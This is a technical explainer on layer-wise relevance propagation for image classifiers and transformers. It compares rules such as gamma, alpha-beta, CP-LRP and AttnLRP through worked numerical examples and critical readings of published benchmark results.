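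Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove that the limits on the size of alpha-beta relevances, unlike the corresponding limit for gradients, do not depend on how large the network's weights are. They also altered each of 1,000 photographs at random, averaged the heatmaps of 25 to 100 altered copies, and measured the distance between two such averages for the same photograph. On the network ResNet-50, after rescaling the maps to a common size, the typical distance for squared gradients was 2.1 to 3.1 times as large as for the positive-only rule, but only 0.9 to 1.3 times as large as for α = 2, β = 1. The steadiness of positive-only maps does not by itself show that they explain predictions better, because a map that ignored the picture would be even steadier.

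### One network under four rules

The network from the previous section had the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the hidden values h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the score 2h₁ − h₂ = 5. The table shows the relevances when both layers use the same rule.

| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 | 1.21 | 3.79 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
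| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 10 | −5 | −6.67 | 11.67 |

For the last row, we assume that h₁ divides its relevance between its two inputs in proportion to their contributions. Both contributions are positive, so the formula as written would make h₁ send out twice the relevance it received.

The relevances in every row sum to the score of 5, yet x₁ looks irrelevant, helpful or strongly harmful depending on the rule. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 1, so −6.67 does not measure the effect of removing x₁. Because the explanation depends on the rule, anyone who publishes an LRP heatmap should state the rule for each layer, its parameters and how biases were treated.

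According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, gives more robust explanations that come closer to Shapley values in practice. In this network, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 4.5 if absent inputs count as zero. A γ of about 0.17 in both layers reproduces them, but γ = 1 overshoots them, so raising γ brings the result closer only up to a point.

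### A rule for pixels

The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume inputs that are zero or positive. ReLU outputs meet this condition, but pixels often don't, because most image software first subtracts an average brightness, which makes dark pixels negative.

The bounded-input rule, which Montavon and colleagues derived for the first layer, uses the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take, lᵢ and hᵢ:

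mᵢⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

where w⁻ equals the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The numerator measures how much higher the neuron's sum is than it would be if this pixel had its least favourable value.

Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1, and a neuron has a weight of 1 on a pixel with value 0.8 and a weight of −1 on a black pixel. The basic rule gives all the relevance to the bright pixel. Under the bounded-input rule, the numerators are 0.8 for the bright pixel and 1 for the black pixel, so the black pixel receives 56% of the relevance. It receives relevance because a white pixel in its place would have kept the neuron off. A heatmap of a handwritten 3 can therefore highlight the blank areas where an 8 would have ink.

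The numerators are never negative, so the rule cannot separate helpful from harmful pixels within one neuron's patch. The limits l and h must be in the same units as the network's input. If the software rescales each colour channel differently, black and white have different values in each channel, so each channel needs its own l and h.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. Later ones use a composite, which chooses a rule for each layer based on its type and position. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic or epsilon rule for the fully connected layers at the top, the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below, and a special rule for the input pixels.

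They reason that the top of the network is a fairly simple function, so the basic rule can track evidence for and against a class there. The long stack of convolutional layers is strongly nonlinear, and it is often hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or harmed. Favouring positive contributions in these layers assigns relevance to groups of pixels instead. For the first layer, some composites use the flat rule, which divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. This marks the patches that mattered without distinguishing the pixels inside them.

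Composites became common because their heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues then tested them on the classifier CaffeNet, using about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, and on the deeper classifier VGG-16, using the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. People had already drawn boxes around the objects in both sets.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the bounding box of the correct class. A second, weighted measure multiplies this share by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area, so small objects count for more and an evenly spread heatmap scores 1. Their composites used the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones.

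| Rules | CaffeNet, weighted | VGG-16, weighted | VGG-16, plain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2, flat rule for pixels | 2.72 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite with α = 2 | 2.48 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
| Composite with α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| α = 2 in every layer | 1.84 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| α = 1 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

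The composite with α = 2 and the flat rule has the highest value in all three columns, except for a near tie with guided backpropagation, an older method that reached 0.710 on the plain share for VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly outperform the other methods. This fits the results for CaffeNet better than those for VGG-16, where three of the four composites they tried had a lower plain share than using α = 2 in every layer. The basic rule did much worse on VGG-16 than on CaffeNet, which they attribute to VGG-16's greater depth, although the photographs also differed.

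These numbers reflect faithfulness only if the classifiers relied on the objects. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the background with average colours. Covering the object lowered the correct logit more, especially for small objects. This supports the measure on average, though not for every picture. The measure also ignores negative relevance, so it can't show whether composites preserve the evidence against a class, as they are supposed to.

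Composites do not suit every network, either. Samek and colleagues used the positive-only rule for all the image layers of a network that answers questions about pictures of simple geometric objects. An earlier comparison on that task had found that this rule performed better than a composite. They suggest trying it first on any unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to choose. However, it can lose information about which class the heatmap explains.

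### Tuning the rules automatically

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) searched for good γ values on VGG-13, a smaller variant of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups, tried six values from 0 to 10 in each, and ran every combination on two equivalent versions of the network, for a total of 2,592 settings.

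The best settings depended on the measure. The γ of the lowest layers largely determined how stable the heatmaps were under small changes to the picture, and the γ of the fully connected layers had the most influence on how much the heatmap changed with the chosen class. A high γ in the lowest layers appeared to improve faithfulness, localisation and simplicity, which agrees with the reasoning behind composites.

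Grid search becomes impractical if every layer has its own parameter. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly samples settings and moves towards those with better scores. They tuned one rule at a time on 64 ImageNet photographs, with a separate parameter for each layer of VGG-16. The average sensitivity to small input changes was 0.27 for the tuned alpha-beta rule and 1.16 for the basic rule.

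Their faithfulness results are harder to accept. They define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report 1.46 for their method and 2.24 for LIME. They also compare against only one untuned version of LRP, the basic rule, which was already known to do badly on deep networks, so the experiment doesn't show that evolutionary tuning beats an ordinary composite.

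*Playing the Network Backward* recasts the alpha-beta rule as a game between two players who choose routes back through the network, and it adds more settings to tune. One is a temperature, which concentrates relevance on the largest contributions when low and spreads it more evenly when high.

An automatic search for propagation rules also needs a score to optimise, and the choice of score determines what the heatmaps will be good at. A pixel-removal test measures faithfulness better than a localisation test does, but the chosen rule may then depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The final test should at least use images that were not used in the search.

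### Explaining a logit, a probability or a contrast

A heatmap for one logit shows the features that raised it, including those that raised another class's logit just as much. These features do not help explain why one class scored higher than the other. A contrastive heatmap instead explains the difference between the two logits.

Suppose the worked network has a second class with the logit h₁ + h₂ = 4. The basic rule gives x₁ and x₂ relevances of 0 and 5 for the first class, and 3 and 1 for the second. The contrast, first class minus second, is −3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which adds up to the first class's lead of 1. So x₁ favours the second class, even though it has zero relevance for the first. Setting x₁ to zero confirms this by raising the lead from 1 to 2.

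A user can compute a contrast by subtracting one heatmap from the other, or by adding an output neuron that computes the difference, here h₁ − 2h₂, and starting LRP from there. The two methods can give different results. With the basic rule, both give −3 and 4. With the positive-only rule in both layers, subtraction gives −0.33 and 1.33, while the added neuron gives 0.33 and 0.67, so even the sign for x₁ changes. The mismatch arises entirely in the last layer, so using the basic rule there removes it, whatever rules the lower layers use.

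Starting from the winning class's probability instead of its logit only rescales the heatmap, because every message is proportional to the starting relevance. The calculation has to pass through the softmax to include the other classes. For gradient times input with two classes, this multiplies the contrast by the product of the two probabilities. Here the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the attributions are about −0.59 and 0.79. They add up to 0.20, not to the probability of 0.73, and they shrink towards zero as the winning class's probability approaches 1. For LRP, a contrast of logits is usually the better choice.

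The positive-only rule also causes problems when the starting logit is negative. If the logit is −2, the rule gives negative relevance to the neurons that raised it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that this can reverse the signs of the entire heatmap. The basic rule avoids this problem in the last layer because it divides a negative score by a negative sum.

Comparisons between methods should also use the same model output. In their question-answering study, Samek and colleagues applied gradient times input to the logit but measured occlusion by the change in probability, so some of the disagreement between the two methods may come from this difference.

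### Implementation invariance and batch normalisation

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Implementation invariance requires an explanation method to give both the same explanation for every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in 2017 and argued that LRP violates it. Their counterexample uses two small ReLU networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

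The networks f and g subtract the 1 at different points but always give the same output, which is 1 for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. Suppose LRP leaves biases out of the denominator, so that the inputs' relevances sum to the full score. In f, the contributions to the last neuron are 3 and −1, which gives relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the contributions are 2 and −1, which gives relevances of 2 and −1.

The result depends on the treatment of biases. If they stay in the denominator and absorb their share of the relevance, the basic rule gives 3 and −1 for both networks, because it then equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function. The claim in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that LRP fails implementation invariance is therefore too broad. The gamma rule does fail it, even with biases included. With γ = 1, it gives 1.5 and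 −0.25 for f, but 1.6 and −0.33 for g.

Batch normalisation makes this a practical problem. Its averages are fixed after training, so engineers can merge it with a neighbouring linear layer. If a layer computes wx + b and batch normalisation then subtracts an average μ, multiplies by s and adds t, one layer can do both jobs:

w′ = s · w, and b′ = s(b − μ) + t

Merging a batch normalisation layer into the layer before it, called folding, leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the heatmap. Take a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1, followed by a batch normalisation that adds 1, so that the output and its relevance are both 3. With separate layers, the positive-only rule passes 2 units of relevance back through the batch normalisation, all to the first input. After folding, the rule divides the relevance between the first input's contribution of 3 and the added 1, so the first input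 receives three quarters of it, or 2.25.

Folding is harder when batch normalisation comes before a ReLU and the next linear layer, as in DenseNets. Pahde and colleagues swap the batch normalisation and the ReLU in this case, and adjust the ReLU's threshold to keep the output the same.

They also compared heatmaps with and without folding on four networks, using photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. In a test that blurred the most relevant regions first, folding improved the score of a composite of the epsilon and positive-only rules from 0.26 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 and from 0.36 to 0.39 on VGG-16, but left it at 0.30 on ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, folding lowered the score of a composite with α = 2 from 0.29 to 0.20. Folding usually helps, but users should check its effect on their own network and rule.

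Folding makes the explanation independent of whether batch normalisation is a separate layer. It does not help with f and g, which contain no batch normalisation. Pahde and colleagues point out that LRP depends on a network's structure by design, and that a user may well want different explanations for networks that compute the same answer in different ways. That defence is weak for batch normalisation, where the networks differ only in how they divide the same computation into layers. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, cannot be folded this way because it computes its averages separately for each input.

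### Software

Zennit, a library for PyTorch, includes ready-made composites such as EpsilonPlusFlat, which uses the epsilon rule for fully connected layers, the positive-only rule for convolutional layers and the flat rule for the first layer. Pahde and colleagues used Zennit for their heatmaps and a companion library, Quantus, for their measurements. Captum also offers LRP for PyTorch, and Zhang and colleagues used it for their baselines. iNNvestigate supports Keras and TensorFlow, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it for VGG-16. In any of these libraries, users of the bounded-input rule have to supply the lowest and highest pixel values themselves, because a trained network does not store them.

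## Applying relevance propagation to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, consist largely of weighted sums, and the epsilon and gamma rules work on those as before. Three other operations need new rules: multiplying quantities that both depend on the input, applying softmax inside the network and not only at the end, and dividing by statistics computed from the input.

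### Attention in brief

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. Vision transformers do the same with square patches of an image. An attention head then mixes information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. To compute its output for token j, the head compares that token's query with every token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values:

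zⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d, aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zⱼₖ), oⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢvᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the aⱼᵢ are the attention weights. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their combined output to the token's existing vector. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each token separately. Normalisation layers before or after these steps bring each token's vector to a standard scale.

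Suppose a query in an attention head gives two tokens, A and B, scores of 1.10 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 4 and −4, the head outputs 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2.

Using the attention weights themselves as the explanation would be misleading, because they show B as a modest positive influence when B lowers the output. They also stay the same whichever class the user wants to explain.

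### Where the earlier rules break

On ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule equals gradient times input and conserves relevance. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that two components of a transformer break this conservation for gradient times input.

The attention head is one place where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance. The derivative of *a* · *v* with respect to *a* is *v*, so gradient times input assigns the full product to *a*. It also assigns the full product to *v*, which counts it twice. The softmax adds a further mismatch, because each score affects every weight. Ali and colleagues show that, for centred inputs, the excess relevance depends on the covariance between the scores and the token vectors. That covariance is rarely zero, since the head computes the scores from those same vectors.

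The other is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(ε + variance)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For this operation, gradient times input keeps only a fraction ε / (ε + variance) of the total relevance, or about one millionth when the variance is 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The individual attributions need not be small, but they cancel almost exactly because doubling every entry of the vector also doubles its standard deviation, which leaves the output nearly unchanged.

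Ali and colleagues confirmed the problem on a transformer that classifies handwritten digits from graphs of image patches. Across examples, the sums of the gradient-times-input attributions were almost anticorrelated with the scores they should have equaled.

### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights fixed

Their remedy, now usually called CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants while it computes the explanation. The head then becomes a weighted sum of the values, and the basic rule applies:

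R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢvᵢ / (Σₖ aⱼₖvₖ) · Rⱼ

In the example, A receives 3, B receives −1, and the queries and keys receive nothing. For layer normalisation, CP-LRP likewise holds the divisor constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, a weighted sum. Users can implement both steps by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants when computing derivatives, and then running ordinary gradient times input.

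Ali and colleagues compared the variants on nine datasets, including film reviews, tweets, dialogue and molecules. In one test, they started from a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and averaged the probability of the correct class. In another test, they removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the logits. The table shows the results for two sets of film reviews.

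| Method | Restoring, IMDB (higher is better) | Restoring, SST-2 | Removing, IMDB (lower is better) | Removing, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation divisor fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both fixed (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

CP-LRP beat gradient times input on all nine datasets in both tests. Most of the gain came from the change to layer normalisation. Fixing the attention weights alone helped little, and on IMDB it slightly lowered the result of the restoring test. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the normalisation rule but weaker evidence for the attention rule.

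They also used CP-LRP to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between the positive and negative logits and compared the relevance of people's names. Male and female names showed no consistent difference, but "lee" and "barry" pushed the classification towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" pushed it towards negative.

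Implementations also differ, less visibly, in how they handle the MLP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions, including that of Ali and colleagues, applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and used the ordinary gradient for the MLP's nonlinear function. The gradient is the function's slope, whereas LRP would use the ratio of its output to its input. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, the two can differ in sign. At an input of −1, the slope is about −0.08 and the ratio is about 0.16. Two heatmaps labelled CP-LRP may therefore have been calculated differently.

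### AttnLRP: dividing relevance between the factors

A token can matter by changing where the network attends, even if its own value adds little. CP-LRP cannot show this effect, so *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

They divide the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. For the product of attention weights and values, where p numbers the entries of the value vector, this gives

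R(aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ aⱼᵢvᵢₚ / (2oⱼₚ) · Rⱼₚ, and R(vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢvᵢₚ / (2oⱼₚ) · Rⱼₚ

plus a small stabiliser in the denominators. The equal split matches the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. A product stays at zero until both factors are present, so each factor brings in the whole amount in one of the two possible orders. The same rule later divides the relevance of each score between the query and the key.

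For softmax, they expand the function to first order around the actual scores. Leaving out the index j, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ))

This rule does not conserve relevance. Softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all scores are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues treat that default as a bias that may absorb relevance.

In the two-token example, the products for A and B have relevances of 3 and −1. Each product's relevance is split equally between its value and its attention weight, so each gets 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The relevance of A's score is then 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1) = 0.82, which is split equally between A's key and the query. B's score is zero, so it receives no relevance.

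| | Token A | Token B | Token that supplied the query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.91 | −0.50 | 0.41 | 1.82 |

Earlier rules meant to enforce exact conservation through softmax were numerically unstable, because they could assign relevance to a score of zero and the next step backwards divides by that score. When Achtibat and colleagues explained a language model's answer about a Mount Everest article, two such rules produced relevances of up to about 10¹⁵, while those from CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids this problem because its softmax rule multiplies by the score, so a score of zero gets zero relevance.

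AttnLRP in effect keeps the CP-LRP rule for layer normalisation. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition with the root point at zero. Sixt and Landgraf showed that this theory can justify many different rules, so the derivation adds little support for this one, and the case for AttnLRP depends on experiments.

Achtibat and colleagues ran the removal test on a vision transformer and on the language model LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. For two question-answering models, they counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer. The methods they compared included gradient-weighted attention rollout, which weights the attention in each layer by gradients and then combines it across successive layers.

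| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, answer found | Flan-T5-XL, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
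| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On the vision transformer, nearly all of AttnLRP's improvement over the original CP-LRP comes from the gamma rule in the linear layers. Once both methods use it, AttnLRP leads by only 0.13. The language models, where Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise and kept the epsilon rule, provide better evidence for the new attention rules.

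The largest gap is on Mixtral, which uses softmax to choose among several MLPs for each token and multiplies input-dependent quantities inside those MLPs. Mixtral therefore has more of the operations that AttnLRP was designed for. But finding the marked answer only measures how plausible an explanation looks, since the model may also rely on other parts of the text. On a second measure of overlap with the answer on Mixtral, AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, scored 0.83 and AttnLRP scored 0.72.

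### Giving relevance to positions

Attention alone ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector P to the embedding E at the input. Others, including the LLaMA models, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that earlier LRP methods gave these components no relevance. Their position-aware LRP treats each input as a token paired with its position. For an added position vector, it applies the basic rule to each entry of the sum:

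R(P) = P / (P + E) · R(P + E)

If an entry of the embedding is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the embedding receives 1.5 and the position receives 0.5. For rotary encoding, the rotation matrix at each position receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half the relevance of the rotated key. The method's other rules all come from AttnLRP.

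Each token's final score combines the relevance of its embedding with that of its position in every layer, counting only positive contributions. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for rotary position encodings conserve relevance, but because the final score leaves out negative contributions, the heatmap no longer adds up to the output and cannot show evidence against a prediction.

They tested the method on LLaMA models and on DeiT, a vision transformer. On LLaMA 2 fine-tuned on IMDB, it scored 0.796 in the restoring test, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. On LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, it scored 0.377 compared with AttnLRP's 0.365 for multiple-choice questions, and 0.562 compared with 0.559 for predicting the next token. On DeiT, its heatmaps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects, but AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons when the most relevant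 patches were removed first.

Position relevance on its own did about as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that it contains real information. But the gain depends heavily on how the method combines relevance across layers. Without separate, positive-only sums for each layer, the method's restoring result on LLaMA 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

### The equal split depends on how a product is grouped

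You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, challenge AttnLRP's treatment of both products and softmax. Their objection to the product rule is that it violates implementation invariance, and they show this with a product of three inputs:

y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, x₃ = 4 and y = 24

A network can compute (x₁x₂)x₃ or x₁(x₂x₃). In the first case, the equal split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, and then 6 each to x₁ and x₂. In the second case, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

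| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Achtibat and colleagues' rule for products of any number of factors divides the whole product in one step, which would give 8 to each input. The fault therefore comes from applying the rule to one pair at a time. You and colleagues suggest merging larger parts of the attention block before propagating relevance, much as engineers fold batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, but they did not build such a method.

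CP-LRP would avoid this inconsistency. If we treat x₃ as the value and hold the other factors fixed, x₃ gets the full relevance of 24 under either grouping. But the other two inputs get none, although setting either to zero would make the output zero.

To test the problem in trained networks, You and colleagues built two small attention models without softmax and gave them the same weights. One computed (QKᵀ)V and the other computed the equivalent Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. The models classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy.

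AttnLRP's attributions for the two models had an average correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both models, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, so invariance alone evidently does not make an explanation agree with the effects of removal. The leave-one-out correlations need some caution because You and colleagues rescaled each map to add up to one before comparing them. If they divided each map by its total, a map with a negative total would have had its signs reversed.

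### Does the softmax rule help?

You and colleagues then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, a 12-layer language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They obtained leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time, so that no other token could attend to it, and recording the drop in the predicted class's logit. They also ran removal tests in both orders, removing one token at a time from the short SST reviews and blocks of 16 tokens from the longer IMDB reviews.

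| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: LeRF minus MoRF | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: LeRF minus MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP is slightly ahead in the removal test. On IMDB, the two methods correlate almost equally with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP leads in the removal test. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. The SST correlations support this, but the IMDB correlations hardly do.

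They also replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with CP-LRP's in only some layers. On SST, changing the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for changing all twelve. Changing the first six raised it only to 0.29. On IMDB, by contrast, changing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

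The same experiment shows that the 0.04 lead in the SST removal test is too small to rank the two methods reliably. Using CP-LRP's rules in every layer except the first gave a difference of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for using them in all layers, so changing the rules in a single layer shifted the result by 0.19.

You et al. suggest two reasons why the softmax rule might go wrong. Equal attention weights may reflect softmax's default rather than evidence in the tokens. The rule also relies on slopes at the current scores, which may poorly predict the large change caused by removing a token.

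The two-token example points to another possible reason. When a token is masked, softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens. In a single head whose values are single numbers, the output falls by

aᵢ(vᵢ − o) / (1 − aᵢ)

which is 6 for A and −2 for B. Whether a token matters by this measure depends on how its value differs from the head's average output. AttnLRP's softmax rule contains the same difference, since R(zᵢ) = zᵢaᵢ(vᵢ − o) / 2 here, but it multiplies by the raw score. If the scores were 0 and −1.10 instead of 1.10 and 0, the attention weights, the output and the effects of masking would all be unchanged. AttnLRP's relevance for B would nevertheless move from −0.50 to −0.09. CP-LRP would still give 3 and −1, which happen to be in the same proportion as 6 and −2. It has its own blind spot, though. If both values were 4, masking either token would change nothing, yet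 CP-LRP would assign relevances of 3 and 1.

### What the dispute turns on

CP-LRP explains a prediction taking the network's attention weights as given, while AttnLRP is also meant to explain why the network attended where it did. CP-LRP may be enough for a user who wants to know which words supplied the evidence, but it can miss a word whose main effect is to draw attention towards other words or away from them.

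The choice of test matters just as much, because high agreement with leave-one-out does not guarantee a good removal order. Leave-one-out itself did worse than both LRP methods in the removal tests on BERT, and on IMDB its result was less than half of theirs. A removal test deletes many tokens in succession, so unlike a leave-one-out score, it also reflects how tokens overlap and interact.

The experiments also used different models. In the removal test on IMDB, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on LLaMA 2 but lost to it on BERT. The two studies also removed tokens differently, so the model may not be the only cause. You et al. acknowledge that their findings cover only BERT and a simple attention network, and that masking can create inputs unlike the training data. Their results therefore don't show how well either method agrees with leave-one-out on a large language model.

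*Playing the Network Backward* gives some further support for holding attention fixed. It reports that sending the full gradient through a vision transformer's attention blocks lowered the heatmaps' score for locating objects from 0.711 to 0.624. But the full gradient is not AttnLRP's rule, and locating objects is a test of plausibility. For now it seems sensible to compute both maps, which takes only one extra backward pass, and to treat tokens on which they disagree as unexplained.

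### Tracing heads and neurons in language models

The backward pass assigns relevance to every neuron on the way to the input, so users can also study a model's internal parts. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. It completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Relevance can therefore help users find neurons that affect the output, although one example does not show how often it does. Their software library, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers (LXT)*, makes these internal relevances available.

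*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the disputed treatment of attention a configurable setting. The method starts from the vector that produces the chosen token's logit and carries it backwards through the network, giving a target vector at each layer and position. The score of an embedding, attention head or neuron is the product of its output and that target. This scores every component with one forward and one backward pass, whereas activation patching, the usual alternative, overwrites one component at a time and reruns the model.

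In each attention head, the method takes a weighted sum of the paths through the query, the key and the value:

μ(query) + μ(key) + μ(value) = 1

If all the weight goes to the value, the method treats the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. Weights of a quarter each for the query and key and a half for the value reproduce AttnLRP's repeated equal splits. The method uses AttnLRP's softmax approximation, so, like AttnLRP, it does not conserve relevance exactly.

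Jantsch and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing token embeddings with zeros. They measured the probability of the correct next token after keeping only the most important tokens and subtracted the probability after removing those tokens. A larger difference indicates a better explanation.

| Method | Factual completions | SQuAD questions | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
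| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The new method performed best on all three tasks, but on SQuAD, averaging the attention weights came within 2.4 points of it. The comparison left out CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the methods most similar to the new one, so it does not show whether adjustable weights work better than the fixed weights those two methods use.

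Other researchers now use relevance to change what a model writes. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) work with models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that are not there. At each generated token, they use AttnLRP to measure what share of the relevance goes to the image or sound. They then adjust the keys and values in every layer to increase that share, with a penalty for departing too far from the original prediction. The adjustments last for one token, and the model's weights do not change. They call the method LIME, but it is unrelated to the explanation method of that name.

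On LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best competing method reached 87.0%. The share of generated descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of present objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of the improvement on this model may come from mentioning fewer objects. On another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, coverage rose from 64.3% to 68.7%, while the share of descriptions with absent objects fell from 46% to 44.5%.

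These gains show that AttnLRP's relevance is useful for steering a model towards its image input. They are only indirect evidence that its heatmaps are faithful. Increasing the total relevance of the image patches could help by making the model rely more on the image, even if that relevance is divided inaccurately among the patches.

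## Testing whether a relevance map reflects the network

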